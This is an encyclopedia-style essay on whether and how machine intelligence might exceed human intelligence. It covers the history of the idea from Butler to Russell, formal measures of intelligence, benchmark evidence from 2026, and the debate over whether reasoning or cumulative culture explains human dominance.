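# Consequences of machine intelligence exceeding human intelligence

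## The claim and where it came from

Machine intelligence would exceed human intelligence if machines became better than people at learning, reasoning, planning and solving problems. Many computer scientists and philosophers expect this to have very large consequences, mainly by analogy with humans. People are weaker than gorillas and slower than horses, yet they decide where both live, and the usual explanation is that people are more intelligent. These writers infer that if intelligence gave humans this control, machines with more of it would also change the world on a large scale.

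The claim that the consequences would be large often comes with a second claim, that people would struggle to predict what a more intelligent machine will do, much as a novice struggles to guess a chess champion's next move. Prediction may be even harder when nobody can tell whether humans or machines are more intelligent, because forecasters then don't know whether they are in the novice's position. Either claim could be true without the other. A rise in sea level can be large but fairly predictable, and next week's lottery numbers are unpredictable but change very little.

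### Terms

An *agent* is anything that perceives and acts, whether or not it is conscious. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, counts people, robots, companies, nations and thermostats as agents. A thermostat qualifies because it senses the temperature and switches the heating on or off.

*Intelligence* usually means the abilities that an agent uses to learn, reason, plan and solve problems. A commuter whose train line has closed uses several of them at once to remember the map, compare the bus with the walk and guess which route will be crowded. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in the short essay *Superintelligence*, defines intelligence broadly, including creativity, social intuition and wisdom as well as "book-smarts". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, prefers a simpler definition, in which an agent's intelligence depends on how well its actions are likely to serve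 its objectives. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, similarly speaks of complex behaviour that helps an agent reach its goals. By definitions of this kind, the commuter's choice is judged only by whether the route was likely to lead home.

*Power* is the capacity to bring about what one aims at, including against opposition. A parent who sets a child's bedtime over the child's protests has power. Russell similarly defines it as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of what others want or do, which is close to his definition of intelligence. If intelligence is effectiveness in reaching goals, then "more intelligence brings more power" is nearly true by definition, and the open question becomes whether anyone can build a machine that is intelligent in that demanding sense. But if intelligence is a set of mental abilities, the same sentence is a claim about the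 world and could be false, since someone can have plenty of ability and little power, as a brilliant prisoner does.

*Human-level AI*, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a system about as able as a typical person on most cognitive tasks. In *Scientific American*'s *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* (2015), the neuroscientist Christof Koch illustrates the standard with an ordinary person who can drive a car, talk about nearly any topic, serve on a jury and plan for a retirement decades away. A program that can do only one of these things, however well, is narrow AI. Koch adds that researchers do not really understand what they mean by "intelligence", which makes it hard to say when a machine has reached the standard.

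*Superintelligence* (ASI) is a system far better than humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. One such system would give better advice on a tax return, a rash and a leaking roof than the best accountant, dermatologist and roofer alive. Bostrom compares it with the best human brains in every significant field. Some authors use a higher standard, comparing it with large groups of experts working together.

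### From Butler to Russell

The idea is older than the computer. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, using the name Cellarius, wrote a letter to *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. The letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, starts by contrasting the fast development of machinery, from the lever to the engines of the steamship *Great Eastern*, with the slow change of plants and animals. Butler argued that people choose which machines to keep and improve, so human use does for machines what natural selection does for animals. He wrote that people were giving machines ever more power to regulate themselves, and that this power would be to machines "what intellect has been to the human race". He predicted that humans would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans.

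Butler thought this might be quite comfortable, since machines would need people to feed, repair and reproduce them and would therefore treat people well. He then demanded the destruction of every machine, adding that if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun. It is unclear how serious he was, as he also regretted in the letter that courtship between steam engines was remote. He did not explain how a machine would come to think, and his evidence was an analogy. He contributed the idea that human "supremacy" comes from intellect, which a successor could have more of.

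Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, gave a reason to think that machines could be intelligent. Turing argued that a digital computer can imitate any other calculating machine, so if a brain is a machine of a suitable kind, a large enough computer with the right program would behave like one. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) also explained, without defending the belief, that this conclusion upsets people because they like to think humans are necessarily superior to the rest of creation, which would mean there is no danger of man "losing his commanding position". Turing suggested that intellectuals feel this most because they value thinking highly and base their belief in human superiority on it.

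Turing took up the consequences the following year in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC talk of May 1951. He said that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" Even if people could keep such machines down by switching off the power at the right moments, he said, they would feel humbled as a species. He added that pigs or rats might in theory overtake humans too, but not for millions of years, whereas the danger from machines, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within a thousand. Turing spoke more strongly in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester. In the passage that Russell quotes, he predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should eventually expect them "to take control". Butler had allowed whole ages for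 the change, and Turing added that the last part of it might be quick.

The statistician I. J. Good offered a mechanism for that quickness. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, imagined starting with a machine whose inborn intelligence matched a small lizard's. Matching a human baby would cost many times as much, and matching the infant Newton would cost only slightly more than that. People could educate this machine and ask it to design a better one. Good guessed the date would be 1978. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the idea its standard form. An "ultraintelligent machine" can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good added that ultraintelligent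 machines would design all the later machines, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

Julius Lukasiewicz put that last thought more generally in 1974, when he wrote that "a merely intelligent man" was unlikely to be able to predict the impact of an ultraintelligent device (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments by Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog, 2012). The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) made this difficulty central to *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He predicted a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth and named it the Singularity, a point at which "our models must be discarded". He also argued that intelligence could matter this much because animals adapt mostly at the pace of natural selection, which has to try things out in the world, while humans can run "what if's" in their heads and so solve many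 problems thousands of times faster. On this view, machines that ran such simulations faster still would open a similar gap between themselves and humans.

Bostrom turned these scattered remarks into a systematic argument. The 2009 essay's premise about humans is that they owe their dominant position to their brains rather than to strong muscles or sharp teeth. It also lists advantages that machines would have over brains, including components that run about a million times faster than neurons and the ability to copy a fully trained mind. In the book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) examined how such a system might arise and the problem of controlling it, and compared humanity's future position to that of gorillas now. Brundage (2015), reviewing the book for *Futures*, judged it clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than earlier work.

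In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell brought the argument into mainstream computer science with a question adapted from a comic novel about academics: "What if you succeed?" Russell observed that researchers had always aimed at human-level or superhuman AI but had hardly considered what would happen if they achieved it. Russell answered that everything civilisation offers is a product of intelligence, so access to considerably more of it would be "the biggest event in human history". Russell also named the comparison with gorillas the gorilla problem. The book and the later essay argued that a very capable machine pursuing a badly specified objective would be enough to cause trouble, whereas many readers had assumed that the machine would have to become conscious or hostile.

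Six authors over a century and a half agree, but not all of them reached their judgments independently. Good's 1962 essay opens with Turing, Vinge quotes Good at length, and Russell builds on Turing's prediction. Muehlhauser describes the ideas as growing and changing while they "passed from mind to mind". Their agreement shows that the argument appeals to able people, but its premises still need evidence of their own.

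### Three separate questions

Whether machines will surpass humans is a different question from what would follow if they did, and from whether that would be good. Evidence on one of these questions is often little help in answering the others.

Predictions about whether and when machines will exceed human intelligence have a poor record in both directions. Good's ultraintelligent machine had not arrived by 1978 or by the end of the twentieth century, though in 1965 he thought it more likely than not that one would be built by the century's end. Vinge's window, from 2005 to 2030, is still open. Confident denials have failed too, at least in other sciences. Russell recalls that in September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the hope of power from atoms as "moonshine", and that Leo Szilard read the report the next morning, went for a walk and conceived the nuclear chain reaction.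 A missed date shows only that the predicted timing was wrong. How much superintelligence would change the world is a separate question, so someone could think it is a century away and still expect it to transform the world, or expect it next year and think its effects would be modest.

If machines came to exceed human intelligence, the consequences could be very large even if no machine took control. Russell (2022) considers what would happen if general-purpose AI, defined as systems that can quickly learn to do well at any task people do well, raised everyone on Earth to a living standard that would count as respectable in a rich country. World output would rise from $76 trillion a year to about $750 trillion. Growth of that size per person took 190 years, from 1820 to 2010, and a long run of inventions, but Russell's case assumes only better use of existing technology. The figure is an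 illustration, and Russell warns that politics and economics could prevent this. Koch points out that even a narrow system with control of nuclear missiles could cause a catastrophe. So the claim about size has to be that greater-than-human intelligence, given some access to the world, would be sufficient for very large changes, not that it would be necessary.

Writers who agree that the consequences would be large disagree about whether they would be good, and some have expressed conflicting views themselves. Butler predicted that machines would treat humans kindly, yet called for war against them. Good wrote in 1959, in a passage that Muehlhauser reprints, that the result might be "a Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race", and by 1965 he held that human survival depended on building the machine early. Bostrom (2009) calls it an open question whether the consequences would be for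 better or worse.

In 2022, Russell could still describe AI systems' understanding of language as brittle and often parrot-like. As of December 2026, AI systems have proved theorems that specialists had failed to prove for decades, and they do a growing share of the research that produces their successors. The claim now has practical importance because governments and companies are making decisions that depend on how AI develops next.

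### The steps of the argument

Set out in order, the reasoning has seven steps. An objection to one of them may leave the others standing.

1. There is a clear enough sense in which a machine could be more intelligent than humans, even though abilities come in many kinds and a machine may be ahead in some and behind in others.
2. Intelligence is what sets humans apart from other animals, more than hands, speech, numbers or the knowledge that people inherit from earlier generations.
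3. The relation between humans and other animals is a fair guide to the relation between more intelligent machines and humans.
4. Greater intelligence brings greater power, and it goes on doing so above the human level.
5. Obstacles that thinking alone does not remove, such as slow experiments, scarce materials and the resistance of other agents, leave most of that power intact. The consequences would then be very large, and they would arrive sooner if machines could improve machines.
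6. People cannot foresee in detail what an agent more intelligent than themselves will do, though they may be able to foresee that it will get what it aims at.
7. When nobody knows whether humans or machines are ahead, forecasters do not know how far to trust even that limited prediction, and the consequences are harder still to forecast.

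## What it means for a machine to be more intelligent than a human

A pocket calculator is better than any person at long division, but nobody considers it more intelligent than a person, because it can only do arithmetic and intelligence covers many abilities. Judging whether a machine exceeds human intelligence therefore requires a way to compare two sets of abilities when the machine may be better at some tasks and worse at others. It also requires choosing which human to compare the machine with, since people differ a great deal.

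### A single score for every agent

One approach is to combine an agent's results on every task into a single score. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, computer scientists who later worked at Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known version in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and looked for what these had in common. They concluded that an agent's intelligence is its ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and wrote a formula for it.

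An environment, in their sense, is anything an agent can act in, such as a card game or a job. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well the agent is doing. In one of their examples, two 50-cent coins are tossed repeatedly, and a player guesses each time how many will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. An intelligent player would also notice if the coins were biased and change the guess.

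The formula for an agent's score, Υ (upsilon), is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, treated as a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, and Σ means adding up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter include only environments where the total cannot exceed 1.
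- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts for 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description for about a millionth.

Legg and Hutter weighted environments because there are infinitely many, and they cannot all have equal weight. They gave simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58, but people who set intelligence tests accept only 10.

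Because Υ is a single number, any two agents either tie or one scores higher, which makes the ranking a *total order*. An agent that acts at random scores near the bottom. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, because Deep Blue can only play chess, and chess is just one environment with a small weight. AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every possible environment, scores highest, but no real computer could run it. Legg and Hutter did not know where a human would rank, but they thought a person might not score very high compared with some learning programs, because much of the human brain is specialised for handling signals from the senses.

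Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggested testing agents on a random sample of environments instead. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

A more serious problem is that K depends on the *reference machine*, the imaginary computer that runs the programs. A description of chess is short on a computer with the rules of chess built in and longer on one without them. Legg and Hutter knew that changing the reference machine could change the ranking, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple.

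*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that the choice of reference machine can raise an agent's score almost to the maximum or lower it almost to zero. For any rule of behaviour that a computer could follow, Leike and Hutter construct a reference machine that gives most of the weight to one environment. This environment behaves normally while the agent follows the rule, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. On that machine the rule scores almost the maximum, even if the rule is to do nothing. They also make AIXI score almost zero by giving most of the weight to an environment that punishes AIXI's first move forever and rewards any other first move.

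Leike and Hutter regard these reference machines as unnatural, and an ordinary one might well give sensible rankings. But nobody has found a satisfactory test of which machines are natural. One could require a short translation between the chosen machine and some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. The preference for simple environments has critics too. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, while an agent's score depends almost entirely on the few at or below 100. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. The formula shows that one could rank all humans and machines on a single scale, though their positions would depend on weights that somebody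 has to choose.

### Comparing task by task

Another approach, without weights, ranks a machine above a human only if the machine is at least as good at every task and better at one or more. This produces a *partial order*, in which some pairs have no ranking because each is better than the other at some task.

In the invented example below, a human and a machine each have a score between 0 and 1 for three tasks.

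| | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Handling objects | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Proving theorems | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Writing code | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Average with equal weights | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Average with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

The human is better at handling objects and the machine is better at proof and code, so neither ranks above the other in the partial order. Picking an overall winner requires deciding how much each task matters. With equal weights the machine wins, but someone who runs a repair workshop might give most of the weight to handling objects, and then the human wins. If proof and code share the remaining weight equally, the lead passes from the machine to the human when handling objects gets about 45 per cent of the total.

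Now suppose the machine's score with objects rises to 0.9. It ties with the human on that task and leads on the other two, so it ranks above the human. It also wins under any weights that give proof or code some importance, so the owner of the workshop no longer has grounds to disagree. A partial order is a demanding standard, but when a machine meets it, the result holds whatever people's priorities are.

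No machine could meet the standard if the list of tasks included everything. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent ranks above any other over all the environments a computer could simulate. They find the first situation in which two agents act differently, then design an environment that leads to that situation and afterwards rewards only the weaker agent's choice. For example, a chess champion would not rank above a beginner if the list included a contest that rewards only players who open with the bad move the beginner prefers.

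The list therefore has to leave some tasks out. *Can machines think efficiently?* (Winchell, 2025) gives a practical reason to keep it finite as well. Evaluators can test every contestant on a finite list of questions with limited computing resources and record the results, but no general method can determine whether one machine beats another on all of infinitely many questions when computation is unlimited.

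### Whether abilities rise together

The choice of weights would matter less if agents that were better at one task were usually better at the rest. This is broadly true of people. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed that a *general factor*, or *g*, contributed to performance on all of them. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), a single factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in people's scores. Psychologists still disagree about whether *g* is a real cause of good performance or only a useful summary of the scores.

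AI models show an even stronger pattern. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability, on one scale. Most of the models had taken only some of the tests. The researchers connected them through shared tests, much as one can compare two tennis players who have never met by looking at the opponents they have both played. They assumed that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability, C, and the test's difficulty, D:

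score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 per cent, and α sets how quickly the score rises as the gap grows. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty is predicted to score 50 per cent. On tests with more than 40 results, these predictions accounted for an average of 81 per cent of the variation in actual scores.

Ho and colleagues admit that no single number fully captures what a model can do. In their results, Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test, and several did worse than predicted on a test involving images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the images test, and at least one did worse on the coding test.

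Studies that look directly for a general factor have found one, but disagree about its size. Krakauer examined 19 models on five benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variation. On a set of four benchmarks, however, the figure fell from 92 per cent among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64 per cent among those released from September 2024, when developers introduced models that reason at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that the ability to search deeply for an answer and the ability to recall a wide range of facts may have become less correlated, but the later group contained only four models, too few to show this.

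In a larger analysis of 156 models and ten benchmarks, in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation. The paper warns that many benchmarks may measure the same thing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews earlier studies, which had mixed results. One found that a single factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variation, while another separated language modelling from reasoning.

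Part of this pattern has a mundane explanation. Among schoolchildren, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Krakauer points out that AI models are similar, since developers design each new model to improve on earlier ones, and later models are better at nearly everything. The models also learn from overlapping collections of text, and companies work to raise their scores on the same well-known tests.

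Even a strong general factor among machines would not put them on the same scale as humans. Taller people tend to weigh more, and so do taller horses, but a horse as tall as a person weighs several times as much. Similarly, a machine that matches a person at one task may be far ahead or far behind at the next. Legg and Hutter noted that a program could get a respectable IQ score by combining specialized methods for number series and shape puzzles, yet be nearly useless at anything else. IQ tests work for people because no human mind is built that way. The general factor is good evidence for ranking one AI model above another, but much weaker evidence for ranking a model above a person.

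### Which human?

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that "human-level intelligence" is ill-defined and amounts to "a sociological comparison", because people vary in schooling, culture and tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks on which to compare them. Majumdar adds that humans are not general problem-solvers in any formal sense, since they do well in the surroundings they have adapted to but fail at large-scale arithmetic that is trivial for a machine.

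Majumdar proposes that any claim about general intelligence should specify the tasks, how often each comes up, how to measure success and what resources the agent may use. Even then, a small change in the mix of tasks can change whether a machine meets the standard. Suppose a machine just meets the standard for an insurance clerk but fails on every handwritten claim. A slight rise in the share of handwritten claims would put it below the standard. Majumdar concludes that claims of general intelligence without these details are undefined rather than false. Once someone supplies the details, others can test the claim.

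Whether a machine is more intelligent than a human can depend on which person or group it is compared with. A machine that translates contracts between forty languages would outperform the median person, who speaks one or two. It may still be worse than the best translator of Finnish contracts into Japanese, or than an agency with a specialist for every pair of languages. A specialist who starts from the machine's draft might do better than either the machine or the agency alone.

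*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets its thresholds for AGI and ASI by comparing machines with different humans. Legg and Hutter co-wrote the report, which uses their 2007 score as a loose guide but doesn't try to calculate it. An AGI is compared with the median human, while an ASI must surpass large groups of experts in virtually all areas of human activity. AlphaGo is not an ASI because it is superhuman only at the board game Go. A system that matched experts across many tasks without surpassing them would fall between AGI and ASI. The theoretical limit is AIXI, which the report calls Universal AI.

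The DeepMind researchers then give a more concrete threshold for ASI. The system should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. A group of that many experts is about the size of a whole specialised research field or a large corporation.

They allow these experts only the technology and knowledge available in 2010, because people become more capable as their tools improve. With no limit on tools, humans could in principle match ASI at any task by building an ASI and asking it to do the task. The researchers also considered defining ASI as a system to which adding a large group of humans makes virtually no difference. They decided against this, partly because it encourages the mistaken idea that people would have no further role. People would still have to use the system to produce things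 they found worthwhile.

These thresholds are useful for different purposes. An employer who wants to automate a call centre needs to know how a machine compares with a typical worker. A government worried about losing control of a machine needs to know how it compares with thousands of specialists working together with modern equipment. A machine could reach the employer's threshold many years before the government's.

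Another choice is whether to count the resources each side uses. Winchell would compare the energy humans and machines use for each answer, which would favour a person at some tasks that a large AI model does equally well. Legg and Hutter treated efficiency as separate from intelligence. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. Their view seems better for the argument about consequences, since a machine that uses a great deal of electricity can still change the world if someone pays for it.

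Researchers also need to check how well people do on the tests. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 people questions from nine AI benchmarks on topics such as irony, humour and moral judgement. On average, the participants agreed with the official answers only 69.7 per cent of the time. On whether a remark was supportive, they agreed 45 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. A machine with a perfect score on such a test would often disagree with the people it was supposed to match. However, the researchers deliberately chose subjective topics, so the finding does not apply to mathematics or programming, where an answer can be right whatever most people think.

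### Machines and humans in late 2026

A machine can be clearly more intelligent than a human even though intelligence has many dimensions. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that houses also have many dimensions, yet a mansion can still be preferable to a shack. The shack may be closer to the shops, but the mansion is better in so many other ways, and by so much, that hardly anyone would prefer the shack.

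Comparing the intelligence of machines and humans does not require a unit of measurement. Joseph Chen's *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) draws on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's distinction between comparative concepts, such as "warmer", and quantitative ones, such as temperature in degrees. People could tell that a fire was warmer than a pond long before anyone had a thermometer. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that very capable machines could have enormous effects before anyone had defined intelligence, just as a forest fire burns people whether or not they understand its chemistry.

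Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a machine's effects don't depend on what people call it. But anyone who wants to know whether today's machines are already more intelligent than humans still has to compare the two, and Carlsmith's example helps less when they are close in ability or have very different strengths. The AI systems of 2026 are excellent at some things but lack other basic abilities, a pattern researchers call *jaggedness*.

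Hardly any individual could match one of the AI results from 2026 that Genewein and colleagues list, and probably nobody could match them all. OpenAI's systems proved that the equations for fluid flow can break down after a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. This is a form of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known questions in mathematics. AI also proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits on how much faster quantum computers can be, and there is a formal version of the proof in the proof checker Lean. In software, AI translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system.

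Yet the same report describes current models as "not yet general enough" to count as human-level AGI. People's clearest remaining advantage is in physical work, such as cleaning an unfamiliar kitchen. Whether this is a gap in intelligence is debatable, since the work depends on hands and senses as well as planning. Legg and Hutter's definition would include physical work, because cleaning a kitchen means achieving a goal in an environment, but a definition limited to "cognitive tasks" might not.

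Some critics instead see a gap in learning. Krakauer cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill rather than intelligence, and that developers can produce skill with enough training data. Krakauer also cites a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac, which found that models' scores reflected acquired knowledge and found little evidence that the models could handle new kinds of problem. The proofs of 2026 weaken this objection, because a model cannot have memorised a proof that nobody had written. They do not fully answer it, because a model can prove a new theorem after training on a vast amount of mathematics and still be slower than a child to learn an unfamiliar game.

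Because machines' abilities are so uneven, machines and humans may never be roughly equal. By the time a machine's weaker abilities match the median person's, its stronger ones will probably be far ahead. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start. This unevenness also means that a list of strengths and weaknesses may be more informative than one overall score. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), by researchers at Google, proposes a way to produce such a list by testing a set of cognitive abilities.

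Others think that human-level intelligence is already here. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work in philosophy, computer science and linguistics, made this case in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026). They judge machines as people judge each other, by gathering evidence rather than relying on one decisive test. According to Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, their article describes three levels of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and the ability to hold an adequate conversation. The next is expert performance, such as an olympiad gold medal and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The highest is a revolutionary scientific breakthrough, which few humans ever achieve.

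Chen and colleagues judged that the leading language models had reached the first two levels. They did not think human-level intelligence required the third, since almost no human would qualify. They concluded that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are already generally intelligent, in a passage reprinted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. The mathematical results of 2026 strengthen their case, because they are at least close to the kind of evidence that belongs at the highest level.

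One online reply, *Turing cycles* (2026), objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), and adds that the bigger problem is the question itself. The difference between the terms matters because an agent can be general if it can attempt many kinds of task, while AGI usually also implies a standard of performance.

People who use the weaker sense can give a much earlier date. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, in the magazine Noema, had already described an earlier generation of models as general. The essay compared them with ENIAC, a 1945 machine that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer, even though modern computers far exceed it. Chen and colleagues and the DeepMind researchers assessed systems from about the same period, and reached opposite conclusions mainly because they set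 different standards.

The argument about consequences may not require settling this dispute. Carlsmith asks whether a system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, engineering, strategy and persuasion, rather than whether it ranks above humans overall. A machine could meet this condition but be worse than humans at other tasks, such as cleaning kitchens, and so rank neither above nor below them in the partial order.

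## Whether intelligence is what sets humans apart

The argument about machines depends on the claim that humans control so much of the Earth because they are more intelligent than other animals. Another possible explanation is that humans inherit farming, metalwork, medicine and writing from earlier generations. A person today could have invented almost none of this alone. If humans owe their position to that inheritance, a machine that was merely cleverer than a person would not automatically have the same advantage.

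### What "defining trait" can mean

Someone who calls intelligence the defining trait of humans may mean that it is essential to being human, that only humans have it, or that it explains humans' position among animals. Any of these could be true without the others.

Aristotle claimed that reason is part of the essence of being human. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he looked for the activity proper to human beings and settled on activity guided by reason, because plants also feed and grow and animals also perceive. Later philosophers condensed his view into the formula that a human is a rational animal. Whether the formula is true does not depend on how many humans there are or how widely they have spread.

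A trait can be unique to humans without explaining their achievements. Only humans have chins, for example, but chins don't explain why humans build cities. Intelligence, by contrast, exists in many species to different degrees. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, note that chimpanzees solve problems that monkeys can't, and that monkeys are much more intelligent than opossums.

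A trait can explain success without being essential or unique. A basketball team may win the league because its players are taller than everyone else's, even though other teams also have tall players and short people can play basketball. The argument about machines depends only on the claim that humans are more intelligent than other animals and that this difference explains humans' position. The claim would be false if something else, such as hands, explained that position instead. It would be true but less useful to the argument if intelligence worked only in combination with something that machines lacked.

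### Reasoning or inherited knowledge

The psychologist Steven Pinker (2010) argues in *The cognitive niche* that reasoning is a major part of what sets humans apart. Almost everything an animal eats is part of another organism, and most organisms have evolved defences. Gazelles run, tortoises have shells and many plants make poisons. Predators normally evolve ways around these defences over many generations. Humans can devise a trap, or a way to soak out a poison, within a single lifetime, and the organisms they eat cannot evolve new defences that quickly.

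Pinker credits language and cooperation between people who are not relatives, as well as reasoning. He argues that the three evolved together because each makes the others more valuable. A woman who teaches her neighbour to fish can still fish herself, whereas if she gives him a fish, she no longer has it. Knowledge is a good thing to trade because the giver loses little and the receiver can gain a lot, and language makes the trade quick. Human ancestors were well placed to start this process because they already had grasping hands, lived in groups and ate some meat, which takes more cunning to get than leaves.

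His example is an armadillo hunt by the Yanomamö people of the Amazon, which the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon described. The hunters recognised an occupied burrow by the insects around its entrance, filled it with smoke from burning termite nests, and sealed the other exits where smoke came out. They dug several holes but missed the armadillo. One man knotted the end of a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it while the others listened at the ground for the knot. They dug where they heard it and found the animal. The hunters had learned some of this from their elders and improvised the rest.

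Boyd and colleagues, who study how cultures evolve, wrote their paper partly as a reply to Pinker. They agree that people are probably better than chimpanzees at planning and reasoning about causes. But they argue that nobody is clever enough to work out alone how to live in any of the places where humans live.

In one thought experiment, a person is stranded on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, in November. The Inuit who lived there made parkas from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. They sewed waterproof boots with needles that made holes narrower than the thread. They had no trees for firewood, so they burned seal fat in lamps carved from soapstone. To catch a seal, they found its breathing hole under the snow, laid a bit of down over the opening, and stood still in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. They had only driftwood,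 horn and antler for bows, so they lashed a web of sinew to the back of each bow to stop it breaking. A newcomer would need most of these things within days.

The Inuit had their tools and knowledge because of *cumulative culture*, the build-up over generations of tools and knowledge beyond what one person could invent. Small changes to a reasonably good bow improve it about half the time, while a large change usually makes it worse. Even the dinner fork went through a series of inferior versions. A solitary inventor's improvements are lost when the inventor dies, but a child who copies the finished bow can start from there, even without understanding it. Someone who copies the bow of the best bowmaker in one village and the sinew plaiting of the best hunter in the next may end up with a better bow than either of theirs without inventing anything. Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human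 life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, argue that modest intelligence applied in this way for generations produces better techniques than any single genius could.

Copying helps a population only under certain conditions. Suppose it takes years to work out how to hunt in a certain place, but a week to copy a hunter. Copiers do better than people who learn for themselves, so copying spreads. Soon most people are copying other copiers, and few of them notice when the herds move. In mathematical models of this process, copiers end up doing no better on average than a population in which nobody copied. Boyd and colleagues conclude that culture helps only if people choose when and whom to copy, or add improvements of their own. According to *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*, people must also do more than follow the majority,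 because otherwise a new and better arrowhead would never catch on.

The two accounts have much in common. Pinker accepts that people build on one another's discoveries, and cites evidence that men in foraging societies do not produce as much food as they eat until they are 18 and do not reach their peak until 32, which suggests that hunting takes a long time to learn. The accounts differ mainly on whether the people who use a technique usually understand why it works. If someone worked it out by reasoning, that person understood it and could explain it to others, but if it accumulated through copying, perhaps nobody ever understood it.

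Boyd and colleagues describe techniques that work even though the people using them don't understand why. In Fiji, taboos stop pregnant and breastfeeding women from eating the sea creatures that are likely to contain dangerous toxins. The women follow the same taboos but give different reasons for them. Cooks in the Americas put chilli in meat, which probably protected people from food poisoning, though the cooks knew nothing about microbes and had to overcome a natural dislike of the taste. It would be even harder for one person to work out how to prepare bitter manioc, which contains cyanide and is made safe by long soaking and toasting. Someone who shortened the process would taste nothing wrong but would be slowly poisoned.

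These examples show that understanding is unnecessary, but the researchers picked them to make that point, just as Pinker picked the armadillo hunt. The Greenland kayak's rudder is a more mixed case, because its development required reasoning, copying and accident. In 1824 a hunter named Jens Reimer wanted to steady his kayak enough to shoot from it. He tried trailing a line behind it, which failed, and then attached a wooden plate like the rudder of a European ship, which was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters copied him badly and, out of embarrassment, hid their crude rudders below the waterline, where they turned out to work. Others refined the design over the next 50 years.

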